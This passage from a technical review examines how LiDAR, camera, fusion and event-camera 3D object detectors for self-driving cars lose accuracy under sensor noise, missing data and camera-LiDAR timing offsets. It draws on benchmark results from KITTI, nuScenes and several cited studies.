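Repeating the corruption with new seeds does not capture differences between training runs. Kong and colleagues use public checkpoints (saved copies of trained models) wherever they can, and MultiCorrupt tests the weights that each detector's developers released. This avoids retraining but usually provides only one trained copy of each design, so a gap of a point or two between two detectors could come from random variation in training rather than from their architectures.

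## How much does sensor noise reduce detection accuracy?

The loss in accuracy depends mainly on which sensor is degraded and how the corruption is distributed across its data. On the KITTI dataset, eight LiDAR detectors lost only about 2 points of average precision for cars when a third of all laser points went missing at random. On nuScenes, a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data fell from 69.2 to 12.1 mAP when its LiDAR kept only four beams, but scored 62.6 with all six camera images missing.

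### Noise in LiDAR positions

In *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested eight LiDAR detectors, trained only on clean data, on 7,481 KITTI scenes with 25 corruptions at five severity levels. A car counted as found only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of their combined volume. On the clean scenes, the detectors averaged 84.6 points of average precision (AP, on a scale of 0 to 100).

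To simulate ranging errors, the group moved every point towards or away from the sensor by a random distance drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The table gives the average loss of detection accuracy for cars.

| Standard deviation of the range noise | AP points lost |
|---|---|
| 4 cm | 1.7 |
| 6 cm | 4.4 |
| 8 cm | 8.8 |
| 10 cm | 13.7 |
| 12 cm | 19.7 |

Tripling the noise from 4 to 12 cm made the accuracy loss about twelve times larger. The overlap rule probably contributes to this steep rise, because a slightly misplaced box still counts as correct until its overlap with the true box falls below 70%. If the two boxes are the same size, a 1.7 m wide car fails this rule once its box is about 0.3 m off to the side.

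Li and colleagues also tested uniform noise and impulse noise, which moves a small share of the points by exactly 20 cm. For these detectors, the overall size of the noise, measured as root-mean-square displacement, mattered much more than its distribution. Uniform noise of up to 20 cm in either direction has a root-mean-square displacement of 11.5 cm and lowered accuracy by 18.2 points, compared with 19.7 for Gaussian noise of 12 cm. Impulse noise on a tenth of the points has a root-mean-square displacement of 6.3 cm and lowered accuracy by 5.0 points, compared with 4.4 for Gaussian noise of 6 cm.

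Range noise mostly shifts the predicted boxes. The share that had the right class and overlapped a real car, but too little to count as correct, rose from 9.8% to 14.5%. The share of correct boxes fell only from 43.8% to 42.4%.

Gaussian range noise reduced accuracy far more for pedestrians than for cars, by 37.0 points compared with 9.7, averaged over the five levels. The four detectors that also handle pedestrians averaged 53.6 points for them on clean data, so they kept less than a third of their pedestrian accuracy. A person is small compared with the noise and returns few sensor points. But when Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise only to the sensor points on objects, pedestrian accuracy fell by just 5.5 points. Noise in the background may therefore cause much of the loss, for example by making a pole look like a person. However, the two tests apply the noise in different coordinates,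 so they can't confirm this explanation.

For scale, simulated snow cost cars 45.6 points on average, more than twice the loss from the strongest range noise.

### Points against voxels

A point-based detector works on the coordinates of individual laser points, while a voxel-based detector divides the space around the car into small boxes (voxels) and summarises the points in each one. Li and colleagues found voxel-based detectors more robust under most corruptions, and suggest that grouping nearby points cancels some of their random error. If the points have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the average of *n* points has an error with standard deviation σ/√n, so averaging four points reduces 10 cm of noise to about 5 cm.

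The table shows how well this explanation fits the results for Gaussian noise on cars, averaged over all five levels.

| Detector | Works on | Clean AP | Loss, noise on all points | Loss, noise on object points only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | Points | 82.8 | 10.0 | 17.6 |
| PV-RCNN | Points and voxels | 86.8 | 13.0 | 20.5 |
| SECOND | Voxels | 83.7 | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| BtcDet | Voxels | 87.3 | 10.8 | 17.1 |
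| SE-SSD | Voxels | 86.4 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| CenterPoint | Voxels | 82.1 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| VoTr-SSD | Voxels | 81.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| VoTr-TSD | Voxels | 86.4 | 5.2 | 7.5 |

When noise affected only object points, all six voxel detectors lost less accuracy than PointRCNN, but when range noise affected the whole scene, four of the six lost more. Averaging the points in each voxel helps only while points stay in the right voxel. If voxels were 5 cm wide and a laser beam ran parallel to one side, range noise of 10 cm would move about 80% of the points into a different voxel, so each voxel would average points that belong in different voxels.

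Only the two VoTr models did clearly better in both tests. They combine voxels using a transformer, a network that weighs information from many places at once. Combining information over a larger area may average out errors in individual voxels, although Li and colleagues did not test this directly. PointRCNN is the only purely point-based detector in the study, so its results may reflect its own design more than point-based detectors in general.

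The two VoTr detectors allow a cleaner comparison of another design choice, the number of stages. VoTr-SSD predicts boxes in one stage, while VoTr-TSD proposes boxes and then refines them. When noise affected the objects, VoTr-TSD lost 7.5 points and VoTr-SSD lost 4.7. Across all eight detectors, the losses were 14.4 points for two-stage models and 9.1 for one-stage models. Li and colleagues suggest that noise makes the initial proposals worse, which then harms the refinement. VoTr-TSD still scored higher under the noise (78.9 against 76.3) because it was more accurate on clean data.

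Averaged over all 25 corruptions, the loss ranged from 10.1 points for CenterPoint to 12.2 for BtcDet. The choice of detector family therefore changes the loss much less than, for example, an increase in range noise from 4 cm to 12 cm.

### Missing points and missing beams

LiDAR detectors lose little accuracy when points disappear at random but much more when the same share disappears in clusters or whole scan lines, as these KITTI results for cars show.

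| What Li and colleagues removed | AP points lost |
|---|---|
| A third of all points, at random | 2.2 |
| 19 of 64 scan layers | 5.9 |
| At most a quarter of the points, in local clusters | 5.2 |
| At most three quarters of the points, in local clusters | 35.8 |

Clustered deletion resembles the missing returns from dark or wet surfaces more closely than random deletion does, because it can remove most of one car. Random deletion thins every object a little but leaves its outline.

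Beemelmanns and colleagues also found that fusion detectors on nuScenes lose more accuracy when LiDAR beams are removed than when points are deleted at random. The five detectors in MultiCorrupt kept an average of 85% to 93% of their clean NDS when 70%, 80% or 90% of the points were randomly deleted. They kept only 63% to 79% when the LiDAR was cut from 32 beams to 16, 8 or 4, even though the cuts to 16 and 8 beams remove a smaller share of the data than the corresponding random deletions.

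Beam spacing explains much of this gap. If 32 beams cover 40 degrees vertically, neighbouring beams are about 1.3 degrees apart, or 0.45 m at a distance of 20 m. About three of them would hit a car 1.5 m high. If only every eighth beam remains, the spacing at that distance is about 3.6 m, and the car may fit between two beams and return no points. Randomly deleting 90% of the points would still leave a few on all three scan lines.

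Because NDS falls more slowly than mAP, MultiCorrupt's figures also understate how many objects go undetected. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports mAP for the same kind of fault. (This is not the Dong whose group built the KITTI-C and nuScenes-C benchmarks.) At the highest severity, 4 beams, BEVFusion kept only 17% of its clean mAP. The paper's results heading lists 8 beams for this level, but its severity definitions list 4.

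### Noise in camera images

Researchers usually test pixel noise together with darkness. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues first darken each pixel value *I*, on a scale from 0 to 1, by raising it to a power γ. They then add noise that grows with the square root of the remaining brightness:

noise standard deviation = σ √(I^γ + 0.0001)

At the highest severity, the test darkens camera images with γ = 5.5 and adds noise with σ = 0.10. A mid-grey pixel falls from 0.5 to 0.022 and receives noise of about 0.015, two thirds of the remaining signal. With clean LiDAR data, six fusion detectors lost between 10 and 28 points of mAP. Because the test applies both changes together, it can't separate the effect of noise from that of darkness.

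MultiCorrupt also darkens images and adds noise to them, and the five detectors it tests kept 93% to 99% of their NDS. The loss is smaller partly because this figure averages three severity levels and uses NDS, which is more forgiving than mAP. In the 2026 results, for example, CMT at the highest severity kept 79% of its mAP but 88% of its NDS.

For four of the six detectors in the 2026 study, dark and noisy images reduced accuracy more than having no images at all. MoME fell from 72.1 to 44.6 mAP in simulated darkness, but only to 63.8 with all six images blank. MoME has several decoders that specialise in different combinations of sensors, and it sends each candidate object to the decoder that suits the available data. It may detect a blank image easily but still use data from a noisy one. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues describe a general version of this problem, in which features from a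 bad sensor enter the shared bird's-eye view and distort the good sensor's features.

These are all fusion detectors with a working LiDAR, so their results do not show how much the same noise would reduce the accuracy of a camera-only detector, which has no second sensor to rely on.

### Camera-only, LiDAR-only and fusion detectors

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* compared the three detector families on nuScenes. The benchmark's faults remove or block data and don't add random noise to pixels or points. In the results below, a detector's mAP stays the same as on clean data when the fault affects a sensor it doesn't use.

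| Condition | DETR3D (camera) | CenterPoint (LiDAR) | MVX-Net (fusion) | TransFusion (fusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.9 | 56.8 | 61.0 | 66.9 |
| Dirt on the lenses | 14.3 | 56.8 | 45.5 | 65.5 |
| Front camera only | 3.3 | 56.8 | 17.5 | 64.4 |
| Half the objects lose all LiDAR points | 34.9 | 28.4 | 34.0 | 34.6 |
| LiDAR covers only the front 180° | 34.9 | 23.5 | 26.0 | 29.3 |
| No LiDAR points | 34.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

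Without LiDAR data, both fusion detectors scored 0, even though all six camera images were intact. PointAugmenting, the benchmark's third fusion detector, also scored 0. With half of the LiDAR's view missing, the first two scored lower than DETR3D, which doesn't use LiDAR.

Transformer detectors use queries, which are candidate objects that the network gradually turns into boxes. According to Beemelmanns and colleagues, TransFusion creates its queries from the point cloud alone and uses the images only afterwards. It fails because an object with no laser points gets no query, even if the object is visible in the camera images. The test that hid half of the objects from the LiDAR supports this explanation. TransFusion scored 34.6 mAP, close to the 33.5 mAP, or about half of its original score, that it would have kept if the cameras had contributed nothing.

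The same design makes TransFusion look very robust to camera faults. According to the benchmark, camera images raise its clean NDS by only 1.5 points, so losing them has little effect on its accuracy. A detector can therefore retain most of its accuracy under camera faults simply because it makes little use of its cameras. MVX-Net depends more on its cameras, and with only the front one working it scored 17.5 mAP, far below the LiDAR-only CenterPoint.

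Song and colleagues conclude from their 2024 survey that detectors combining several sensors are the most robust type. In the camera-fault results above, only TransFusion fits that conclusion. When the LiDAR failed, fusion detectors usually did slightly better than the LiDAR-only detector but no better than the camera-only one.

### Do the rankings hold in 2026?

Dong, Thakkar and colleagues tested six fusion detectors, including four that had also been in MultiCorrupt, on the same corrupted data. The table shows each detector's mAP at the highest severity.

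| Detector | Clean | Four LiDAR beams | Dark, noisy images | No camera images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 69.2 | 12.1 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| UniBEV | 65.3 | 25.6 | 55.4 | 56.7 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 32.6 | 55.4 | 62.0 |
| DeepInteraction | 68.9 | 7.7 | 58.8 | 53.7 |
| SparseFusion | 70.5 | 5.2 | 55.9 | 55.4 |
| MoME | 72.1 | 23.1 | 44.6 | 63.8 |

The detectors still depend more on LiDAR than on cameras. Every detector lost more accuracy when LiDAR was reduced to four beams than when six camera images were missing, and the gap was about 50 points for BEVFusion. With four beams, none of them reached the 34.9 mAP that the camera-only DETR3D scores on clean nuScenes images. The newer detectors, UniBEV and MoME, did better than BEVFusion, but both still lost more than half their accuracy.

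Another test removed all LiDAR points from a 90-degree sector. If objects were spread evenly, a detector that missed every object in that sector would score about 25% lower. BEVFusion's score fell by 21%, so its cameras recovered very little of what the LiDAR had missed. CMT's score fell by 13%.

CMT did best with few beams, as it had in MultiCorrupt. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this partly to CMT keeping camera and LiDAR information in separate sets of tokens, the units of data that a transformer processes, so a fault in one has less effect on the other. They also credit its training with randomly missing inputs. A thinned point cloud resembles that training less than a missing camera does, so the four-beam result is somewhat better evidence of general robustness than good performance with a missing camera would be.

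DeepInteraction was the weakest when cameras failed, losing 15.2 points without images. MultiCorrupt had also ranked it last in that test. Its image and LiDAR features influence each other early and with equal weight, so a fault in either can spread to both.

SparseFusion ranked second in MultiCorrupt, both overall and with few beams, but last with four beams in the 2026 test. Beemelmanns and colleagues credited its MultiCorrupt result to its separate detection branches for each sensor. MultiCorrupt averages over three severity levels, which may have hidden a similar collapse. SparseFusion's other results in the 2026 study are also unusual. It lost only 2.3 points when distant LiDAR points disappeared, while the other models lost 12 to 19, but it lost 38.1 points from the blind sector, while the others lost 9 to 15. These measurements need to be repeated before they can support conclusions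 about its design.

A more serious problem is that UniBEV with the study's own repair module has a higher NDS with badly misaligned sensors (59.4) than on clean data (57.2), although its mAP falls from 65.3 to 52.9. A detector should not improve when its calibration gets worse, so the study's mAP values are a safer basis for comparison than its NDS values.

None of these comparisons includes radar. KITTI has no radar data, and neither MultiCorrupt nor the 2026 study uses the radar recordings in nuScenes. The LiDAR rankings may not apply to radar, because radar's ghost targets behave differently from random range noise.

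### Filtering, retraining and correction

Removing noisy points before detection made car detection worse in tests by Li and colleagues. Their filter compared each point with its 50 nearest neighbours and deleted outliers. It raised the average accuracy loss over all corruptions from 11.0 to 13.6 points. The loss grew by 2 to 3 points for most corruptions, including a small rotation of the objects. Since that rotation adds no noise, the filter was probably deleting useful points from every scene. It helped slightly when the corruption consisted of stray points scattered through the air.

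Li and colleagues varied the training data by randomly altering parts of each object. This reduced the average accuracy loss caused by Gaussian range noise from 37.0 to 32.2 points for pedestrians, but made almost no difference for cars.

Retraining MVX-Net on the faults in the LiDAR-camera fusion benchmark made it more robust to camera faults but not to LiDAR faults. Its average score under camera faults rose from 44.3 to 49.1 mAP, but its score under LiDAR faults fell from 26.4 to 24.6, and its accuracy on clean data fell from 61.0 to 59.4.

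Dong, Thakkar and colleagues leave the detector unchanged and insert a small correction network after the fusion step. The network works in three stages:

1. It rescales the fused features to undo changes that affect the whole scene, such as darkness.
2. It estimates how reliable each cell of the bird's-eye view is. During training, the target for a cell is the share of its original LiDAR points that survived the corruption.
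3. It adds a learned correction, mainly in cells with low reliability.

The network initially makes almost no change, so it does not reduce accuracy on clean data early in training. It raised BEVFusion from 58.8 to 63.2 mAP on dark images and from 12.1 to 17.5 mAP with four lidar beams. UniBEV rose from 25.6 to 33.8 mAP with four beams, the best result in the study. BEVFusion's running time increased slightly, from 70.9 to 76.6 ms per frame.

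The group trained the correction network on the same eight corruptions it used for testing, but did not train the six detectors in the table on them. The comparison therefore shows only that a small add-on can learn to handle known faults, although BEVFusion also gained 5.1 mAP on real nighttime images from the group's test car.

### Event cameras

An ordinary camera records whole images at fixed intervals. In an event camera, each pixel works independently and sends a signal, called an event, when its brightness changes by a set proportion. Each event records the pixel's position (*x*, *y*), a timestamp *t* and a polarity *p* of +1 for brighter or −1 for darker. Bendig, Schuster and Stricker (2026) report in *Sequence-SOD* that event cameras have a time resolution on the order of microseconds and a brightness range of about 140 dB, compared with 60 dB for standard cameras. By the usual convention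 for image sensors, these are brightness ratios of ten million to one and a thousand to one.

Noise in an event camera causes pixels to send spurious events when nothing in the scene has changed. One cause is shot noise. In a simplified example where a pixel sends an event whenever two successive readings differ by 20%, shot noise alone would trigger an event about 16% of the time at 100 photons per reading, but almost never at 10,000. Spurious events from shot noise should therefore be most common at night, when the camera's wide brightness range is otherwise most useful.

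An event with a wrong timestamp has the correct pixel but the wrong time. How much either error matters depends on how the detector represents events.

**Frame-like models** turn the events from a short window into an image and run an ordinary detector on it. If the image only counts events, a spurious event adds one to a single pixel, and timestamp error has no effect unless it moves an event into another window. Some build a time surface instead, which stores the time of the most recent events at each pixel. Timestamp errors then enter the detector's input directly, and a spurious event can overwrite the time of a real one.

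**Recurrent models** also divide the stream into windows, but they carry a memory from one window to the next. A detector can then compare a weak signal with data from a moment earlier. The memory may also preserve a false signal for several windows if the network has not learned to discard it.

**Spiking models** use artificial neurons that accumulate input and send out a spike once they reach a threshold. Bendig and colleagues give the standard equation for a neuron's internal state *U*:

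U[t] = β U[t−1] + W X[t] − S[t−1] θ

Here *X* is the input, *W* is its weight, and β is the fraction of the state kept at each time step. *S* is 1 if the neuron spiked in the previous step and 0 otherwise, and θ is the threshold. With β = 0.8, θ = 1 and a weighted input of 0.4 per event, one spurious event raises the state to 0.4, which then decays to 0.32 and 0.26 without a spike. A real edge that produces an event in every step raises the state to 0.4, 0.72, 0.98 and 1.18, so the neuron spikes at the fourth step. The decay filters out isolated events but also delays the response to real edges.

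Bendig and colleagues measured how much this memory helps on Gen1, a dataset of event-camera recordings from real driving. Their detector processes events in intervals of 125 ms, each divided into five steps of 25 ms. Trained on single intervals, with the neurons reset after each one, it scored 23.38 mAP. Keeping the state across a sequence of intervals raised this to 25.30, and adding random changes to the training data raised it to 26.88. The scores include the effects of whatever spurious events the camera produced but don't isolate them, so the gain suggests that memory helps detection but doesn't measure noise robustness. The scores also can't be compared with mAP on nuScenes, which scores 3D boxes.

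Grouping events into 25 ms steps makes the model tolerant of small timestamp errors. If events arrive evenly, a constant error of 1 ms moves only 4% of them into a neighbouring step, while an error of 50 ms moves all of them by two steps. The grouping also loses most of the camera's time resolution, which is measured in microseconds. Each prediction averages the network's output over the full 125 ms, during which a car at a relative speed of 20 m/s moves 2.5 m.

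## What happens when camera and LiDAR data are out of step?

Late LiDAR data harms object detection far more than late images do. In tests on nuScenes, two fusion detectors lost about 40% of their nuScenes detection score (NDS) when the LiDAR scan was half a second older than the images, but only 6% to 7% when the images were older by the same amount. Correcting for the car's own movement recovered most of the loss from late LiDAR data for parked cars and other static objects, but almost none of it for moving ones.

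These results come from *AsyncBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), which tested existing detectors before adding its own repair network. The detectors, CMT and UniBEV, were chosen because they combine camera and LiDAR features in different ways.

### How a detector combines two moments

The detector UniBEV divides the area around the car into a grid of cells and builds two feature maps on it, one from the images and one from the LiDAR. It then combines the maps cell by cell. If the car is driving at 10 m/s towards a parked van and the LiDAR scan is 0.5 s older than the images, a van that is 30 m ahead in the images was 35 m ahead when the LiDAR scanned it. The van's image features therefore land in cells where the LiDAR map shows empty road, while its LiDAR features land in cells 35 m ahead, where the image map has no van.

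CMT uses separate image and LiDAR tokens instead of building a grid of image features. Each token gets a positional encoding, a set of numbers computed from its 3D coordinates. Each object query also has a 3D position and uses the encodings to find the tokens at that position. In the same example, a query 30 m ahead matches the van's image tokens but not its LiDAR tokens, whose coordinates are still 35 m ahead. A query 35 m ahead matches the LiDAR tokens and may produce a box 5 m too far away.

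Separate tokens helped CMT when one sensor lost data, but they don't protect it from a time offset, because in both designs the two sensors' coordinates have to describe the same moment.

### Late LiDAR scans on nuScenes

The nuScenes team discarded badly synchronised scenes, so Wang and colleagues had to create the delays themselves. They paired each keyframe's images with an older LiDAR scan, varying the delay in steps of 50 ms, the time the LiDAR takes to turn once. Even with no added delay, the data are not perfectly synchronised, because each of the six cameras fires as the laser sweeps past the centre of that camera's view.

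The table gives the NDS of both detectors. The last two columns show the scores after ego-motion compensation, which shifts the older data by the car's known movement.

| Detector and objects | On time | 0.25 s late | 0.5 s late | 0.25 s late, compensated | 0.5 s late, compensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT, all objects | 72.9 | 49.6 | 43.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 |
| CMT, static | 69.0 | 48.7 | 44.2 | 68.3 | 67.5 |
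| CMT, moving | 47.5 | 32.2 | 26.1 | 34.5 | 26.8 |
| UniBEV, all objects | 66.7 | 45.7 | 39.7 | 61.7 | 58.9 |
| UniBEV, static | 63.5 | 45.3 | 41.2 | 62.9 | 62.2 |
| UniBEV, moving | 42.4 | 29.6 | 25.3 | 31.2 | 25.9 |

The scores are best compared within a row. An object counts as moving if its speed is above 0.2 m/s, and the test applies this limit to both the true and the predicted speed. A parked car with a predicted speed of 0.3 m/s therefore counts as both a missed static object and a false moving one. This helps explain why the scores for static and moving objects are both lower than the score for all objects.

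Without compensation, grid and token models degraded almost equally. At a 0.5 s offset, CMT kept 59% of its NDS and UniBEV kept 60%. NDS understates the damage, as it did with missing LiDAR beams. CMT's mAP fell from 70.3 to 24.8 and UniBEV's from 62.0 to 22.2, so each kept only about 35%.

Most of the loss came early, with CMT losing 23.3 points of NDS over the first quarter-second of misalignment and another 6.4 over the next. Once a box's centre is more than 4 m from the true centre, the box fails even the loosest nuScenes threshold, so moving it further does not lower the score.

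Without compensation, a delay of a single LiDAR turn, 50 ms, clearly lowered the original CMT's accuracy. Wang and colleagues plot this result as a curve, but they also report that CMT with their repair network scored higher at a delay of 0.5 s (70.0 NDS and 66.4 mAP) than the original did at 50 ms. The original must therefore have lost more than 2.9 points of NDS and 3.9 points of mAP from the 50 ms delay.

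### What ego-motion compensation can correct

Ego-motion compensation uses the car's recorded position and heading, together called its pose. Let *T(t)* be the transformation from the car's coordinates at time *t* to fixed map coordinates. A point *p* from a scan at time *t₀* has these coordinates at the image time *t₁*:

p′ = T(t₁)⁻¹ T(t₀) p

The first step places the point on the map using the car's pose at the time of the scan. The second converts it back to the car's coordinates using the pose at the time of the image. In the parked van example, the car drove 5 m between the scan and the image, so the correction moves the van from 35 m to 30 m ahead.

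In CMT, compensation changes the coordinates of the late LiDAR tokens before their positional encodings are computed. In UniBEV, it computes where each grid cell was at the time of the scan and copies the features from that position in the older feature map. Neither detector needs retraining.

At a delay of 0.5 s, compensation recovered 20.1 of the 29.7 NDS points that CMT had lost. It recovered 23.3 of 24.8 points for static objects, but only 0.7 of 21.4 for moving objects. The pattern was the same for UniBEV, where compensation recovered 19.2 of 27.0 points overall but only 0.6 of 17.1 for moving objects.

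After compensation, an object's position is still off by its speed over the ground multiplied by the delay. With a 0.5 s delay, any object moving faster than 8 m/s (29 km/h) is more than 4 m from where the LiDAR data places it, beyond even the loosest nuScenes threshold. With a 0.25 s delay, an object must exceed 16 m/s to be that far off, and compensation recovered 2.3 of the 15.3 points CMT lost on moving objects, slightly more than at 0.5 s.

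Compensation also moves a car ahead out of its correct position if that car is travelling at the same speed, but it moves oncoming cars closer to theirs. These effects partly cancel out, which may explain the small net gain for moving objects.

The software also needs the true capture time to look up the right pose. If an old scan has a new timestamp, *t₀* appears equal to *t₁* and the formula leaves every point where it was. The compensated scores therefore apply to late scans with correct timestamps, and the uncompensated scores apply to late scans timestamped as new. For a scan 0.5 s old, CMT scores 63.3 NDS with compensation and 43.2 without it.

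### Late LiDAR or late images?

Wang and colleagues also reversed the test, with the LiDAR on time and all six cameras late. They then removed each sensor, which shows whether late data is better than none.

| Condition | CMT, NDS | CMT, mAP | UniBEV, NDS | UniBEV, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors on time | 72.9 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 62.0 |
| LiDAR 0.5 s late | 43.2 | 24.8 | 39.7 | 22.2 |
| LiDAR 0.5 s late, compensated | 63.3 | 54.1 | 58.9 | 48.2 |
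| No LiDAR | 44.7 | 38.3 | 42.6 | 35.4 |
| Cameras 0.5 s late | 67.5 | 61.2 | 62.7 | 56.1 |
| Cameras 0.5 s late, compensated | 68.8 | 63.5 | 66.2 | 60.8 |
| No cameras | 68.1 | 61.7 | 63.7 | 56.1 |

Late LiDAR data did much more harm than late camera data because these detectors get most of their accuracy from LiDAR. Removing LiDAR lowered CMT's NDS by 28.2 points, while removing the cameras lowered it by 4.8. Without compensation, a 0.5 s delay in either sensor lowered CMT's NDS slightly more than removing that sensor. The difference is larger in mAP, where CMT scored 24.8 with late LiDAR and 38.3 without LiDAR. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* also found that missing LiDAR data did more harm than missing camera data.

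Geometry probably contributes as well. An image shows an object's direction precisely but its distance only roughly, so a fusion detector takes distance mainly from the LiDAR. If the parked van is 3 m to the right of the car's path, its direction changes from 4.9 to 5.7 degrees as the car drives from 35 m to 30 m away. An image from the earlier moment would shift the van sideways by about 0.4 m, while a LiDAR scan from that moment would place it 5 m too far away. The camera loses this advantage when the car turns. At 20 degrees per second, data from either sensor that is 0.5 s old would be off by 10 degrees, which is about 5 m at a distance of 30 m.

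Late images lowered CMT's score less for moving objects (from 47.5 to 45.8 NDS) than for static ones (from 69.0 to 63.8). Without any cameras, CMT scored 46.7 for moving objects and 64.1 for static ones, so images had contributed little to its detection of moving objects even when they were on time.

With compensation, using a late LiDAR scan was much better overall than using none, but at a delay of 0.5 s it was worse for moving objects. On those objects, compensated CMT scored 26.8 NDS with a delay of 0.5 s and 34.5 with a delay of 0.25 s, against 28.3 with the LiDAR removed. UniBEV also did better on moving objects with the late scan than without LiDAR at 0.25 s, but worse at 0.5 s. A system that discards every scan above a fixed age would therefore have to trade accuracy on static objects against accuracy on moving ones. It would also need a detector that works without LiDAR, which rules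 out TransFusion and MVX-Net.

Compensating for late images restored 3.5 of the 4.0 points UniBEV had lost, but only 1.3 of the 5.4 points CMT had lost. The reason for the difference is unclear.

The direction of a timestamp error determines which sensor's data is older in each camera-LiDAR pair. Camera timestamps that are too late, as in *FoMo*, pair each image with a LiDAR scan captured after it. This is less harmful than the opposite error, where LiDAR timestamps are too late and each image is paired with a scan captured before it.

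*UniLION* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested a fusion model under spatial misalignment, with the cameras' assumed angle wrong by up to 5 degrees and their assumed position wrong by up to 0.5 m. Its NDS fell only from 73.6 to 72.8. This is not evidence about delay, because the camera and LiDAR data still came from the same moment and the error did not depend on how fast anything moved. The LiDAR also stayed correctly placed, and images added little to this model's accuracy, since a version trained on LiDAR alone scored 72.3 NDS. Losing the cameras altogether did more harm than misaligning them. A version trained on both sensors and past frames fell from 75.4 to 70.3 NDS when it ran without images.

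### Why one late frame can remove almost every car

Shahriar and colleagues ran MVX-Net with its published weights on KITTI and delayed one or both sensors by up to five frames. Late images had almost no effect, but when the LiDAR was one frame (about 100 ms) late, average precision for cars fell by 88.5%, from 84.1 to 9.7. CMT had a smaller loss on nuScenes at a longer delay, with mAP falling by 49% at 250 ms.

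Much of this gap could come from the datasets' criteria for a correct box. KITTI usually requires 70% box overlap for cars. When a 4.5 m long box shifts lengthwise by 0.8 m, the overlap is (4.5 − 0.8)/(4.5 + 0.8), or just under 70%. If the car carrying the sensors drives at 10 m/s, it covers 1 m in 100 ms, and a shift of that size reduces the overlap to 64%. Without compensation, a detector that relied entirely on the late scan would therefore miss the 70% threshold even for parked cars.

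The next table shows the results of both scoring rules for a parked car that the recording car approaches at 12 m/s (43 km/h). The predicted box is perfect except for the displacement.

| LiDAR delay | Displacement | Box overlap | Correct at 70% overlap? | nuScenes thresholds met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.6 m | 76% | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| 100 ms | 1.2 m | 58% | No | 2 of 4 |
| 250 ms | 3.0 m | 20% | No | 1 of 4 |
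| 500 ms | 6.0 m | 0% | No | 0 of 4 |

With a 100 ms delay, the car's box therefore gets no credit under the overlap rule but still gets about half credit on nuScenes. Compensation would reduce the displacement to zero in every row.

Shahriar and colleagues mention neither an overlap threshold nor ego-motion compensation in their descriptions of the metrics and delay settings. Their result fits a 70% overlap threshold without compensation, because a parked car would then count as missed whenever the recording car drove faster than about 8 m/s (29 km/h). With a 50% threshold, that speed would be 15 m/s (54 km/h), and many cars in town should still have counted as detected. If this explanation is right, the 88.5% loss is a poor estimate for a car that compensates for its own movement and has correct timestamps, but it remains relevant when the timestamps don't reflect the delay.

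Average precision fell from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians and from 73.2 to 32.9 for cyclists. These are proportionally smaller drops than for cars, even though pedestrians' and cyclists' boxes are smaller and tolerate less displacement. At 50% overlap, a pedestrian's box fails after a shift of about 0.2 m, which the recording car covers in 100 ms at 2 m/s. The recording car may have been slow or stationary in many scenes with pedestrians, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

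The group's nuScenes results are closer to those of Wang and colleagues. With the LiDAR one frame late, BEVFusion's average precision fell from 88.8 to 30.5 for cars, from 88.1 to 57.2 for pedestrians and from 75.9 to 46.6 for motorcycles. A frame on nuScenes could mean one LiDAR turn (50 ms) or the interval between labelled keyframes (500 ms), but the longer interval seems more likely. BEVFusion kept 34% of its average precision for cars, close to the 35% and 36% of mAP that CMT and UniBEV kept at 500 ms without compensation. CMT still kept 51% at 250 ms, so a loss this large at 50 ms would make BEVFusion far more fragile than CMT. BEVFusion's scores also stayed roughly constant when the LiDAR delay rose from one frame to five, although going from 50 to 250 ms should have displaced objects considerably further.

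### Synchronised but old

Camera and LiDAR data can be in step with each other and still produce poor detections if both are late. When Shahriar and colleagues delayed both of BEVFusion's inputs by one frame, its average precision for cars fell to 9.6, compared with 30.5 when only the LiDAR was late. Because the delayed images and scan matched, the detector could accurately describe the scene as it had been one frame earlier, but the test compared its output with the cars' current positions. When only the LiDAR was late, the current images evidently preserved some of the accuracy.

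The same distinction appears in a system that detects objects separately in camera and LiDAR data, then combines the boxes. Kuhse and colleagues simulated an 8.5-minute drive with up to 25 ms of jitter and found an average position error of 0.12 m compared with the output at the planned capture times. The error rose to 0.67 m when they added a clock drift of 10 ms every 30 s, which accumulates to about 170 ms by the end of the drive. When they compared the output only with data in the correct relative alignment, the error was 0.41 m both with and without drift. The drift affected all the sensors equally, so it made the result late without making the inputs inconsistent.

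Position error may not account for objects that the system no longer detects, so Kuhse and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found. They treat the output from aligned inputs as the correct answer. The table gives their averages on KITTI, using the reference-point definition from *Sync or Sink?*.

| Largest time difference from the reference point | Average position error | F1 score |
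|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.27 m | 0.83 |
| 200 ms | 0.36 m | 0.76 |
| 300 ms | 0.38 m | 0.72 |
| 600 ms | 0.40 m | 0.65 |

The position error almost stops growing after 200 ms, but the F1 score keeps falling. This is probably because objects with large errors no longer match any ground-truth object, so they drop out of the position average and lower the F1 score instead. An average position error of 0.40 m would look acceptable on its own, even though the system had lost or misplaced many objects.

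These losses look mild compared with the collapse of MVX-Net, but the two tests can't show that combining boxes is safer than combining features, because the timing differences here vary randomly and many are below the stated limit.

### Tracking and late images

For tracking, the only test of both delays found the opposite imbalance. Shahriar and colleagues used MMF-JDT, a model that detects and tracks cars jointly by combining image and LiDAR features, on KITTI. They measured multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which subtracts three types of error from a perfect score:

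MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false detections + identity switches) / number of real objects

When images were three frames late, or about 300 ms, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) fell by 73%. Identity switches, in which the tracker gives an existing car a new identity or confuses it with another car, rose sharply as the camera delay grew.

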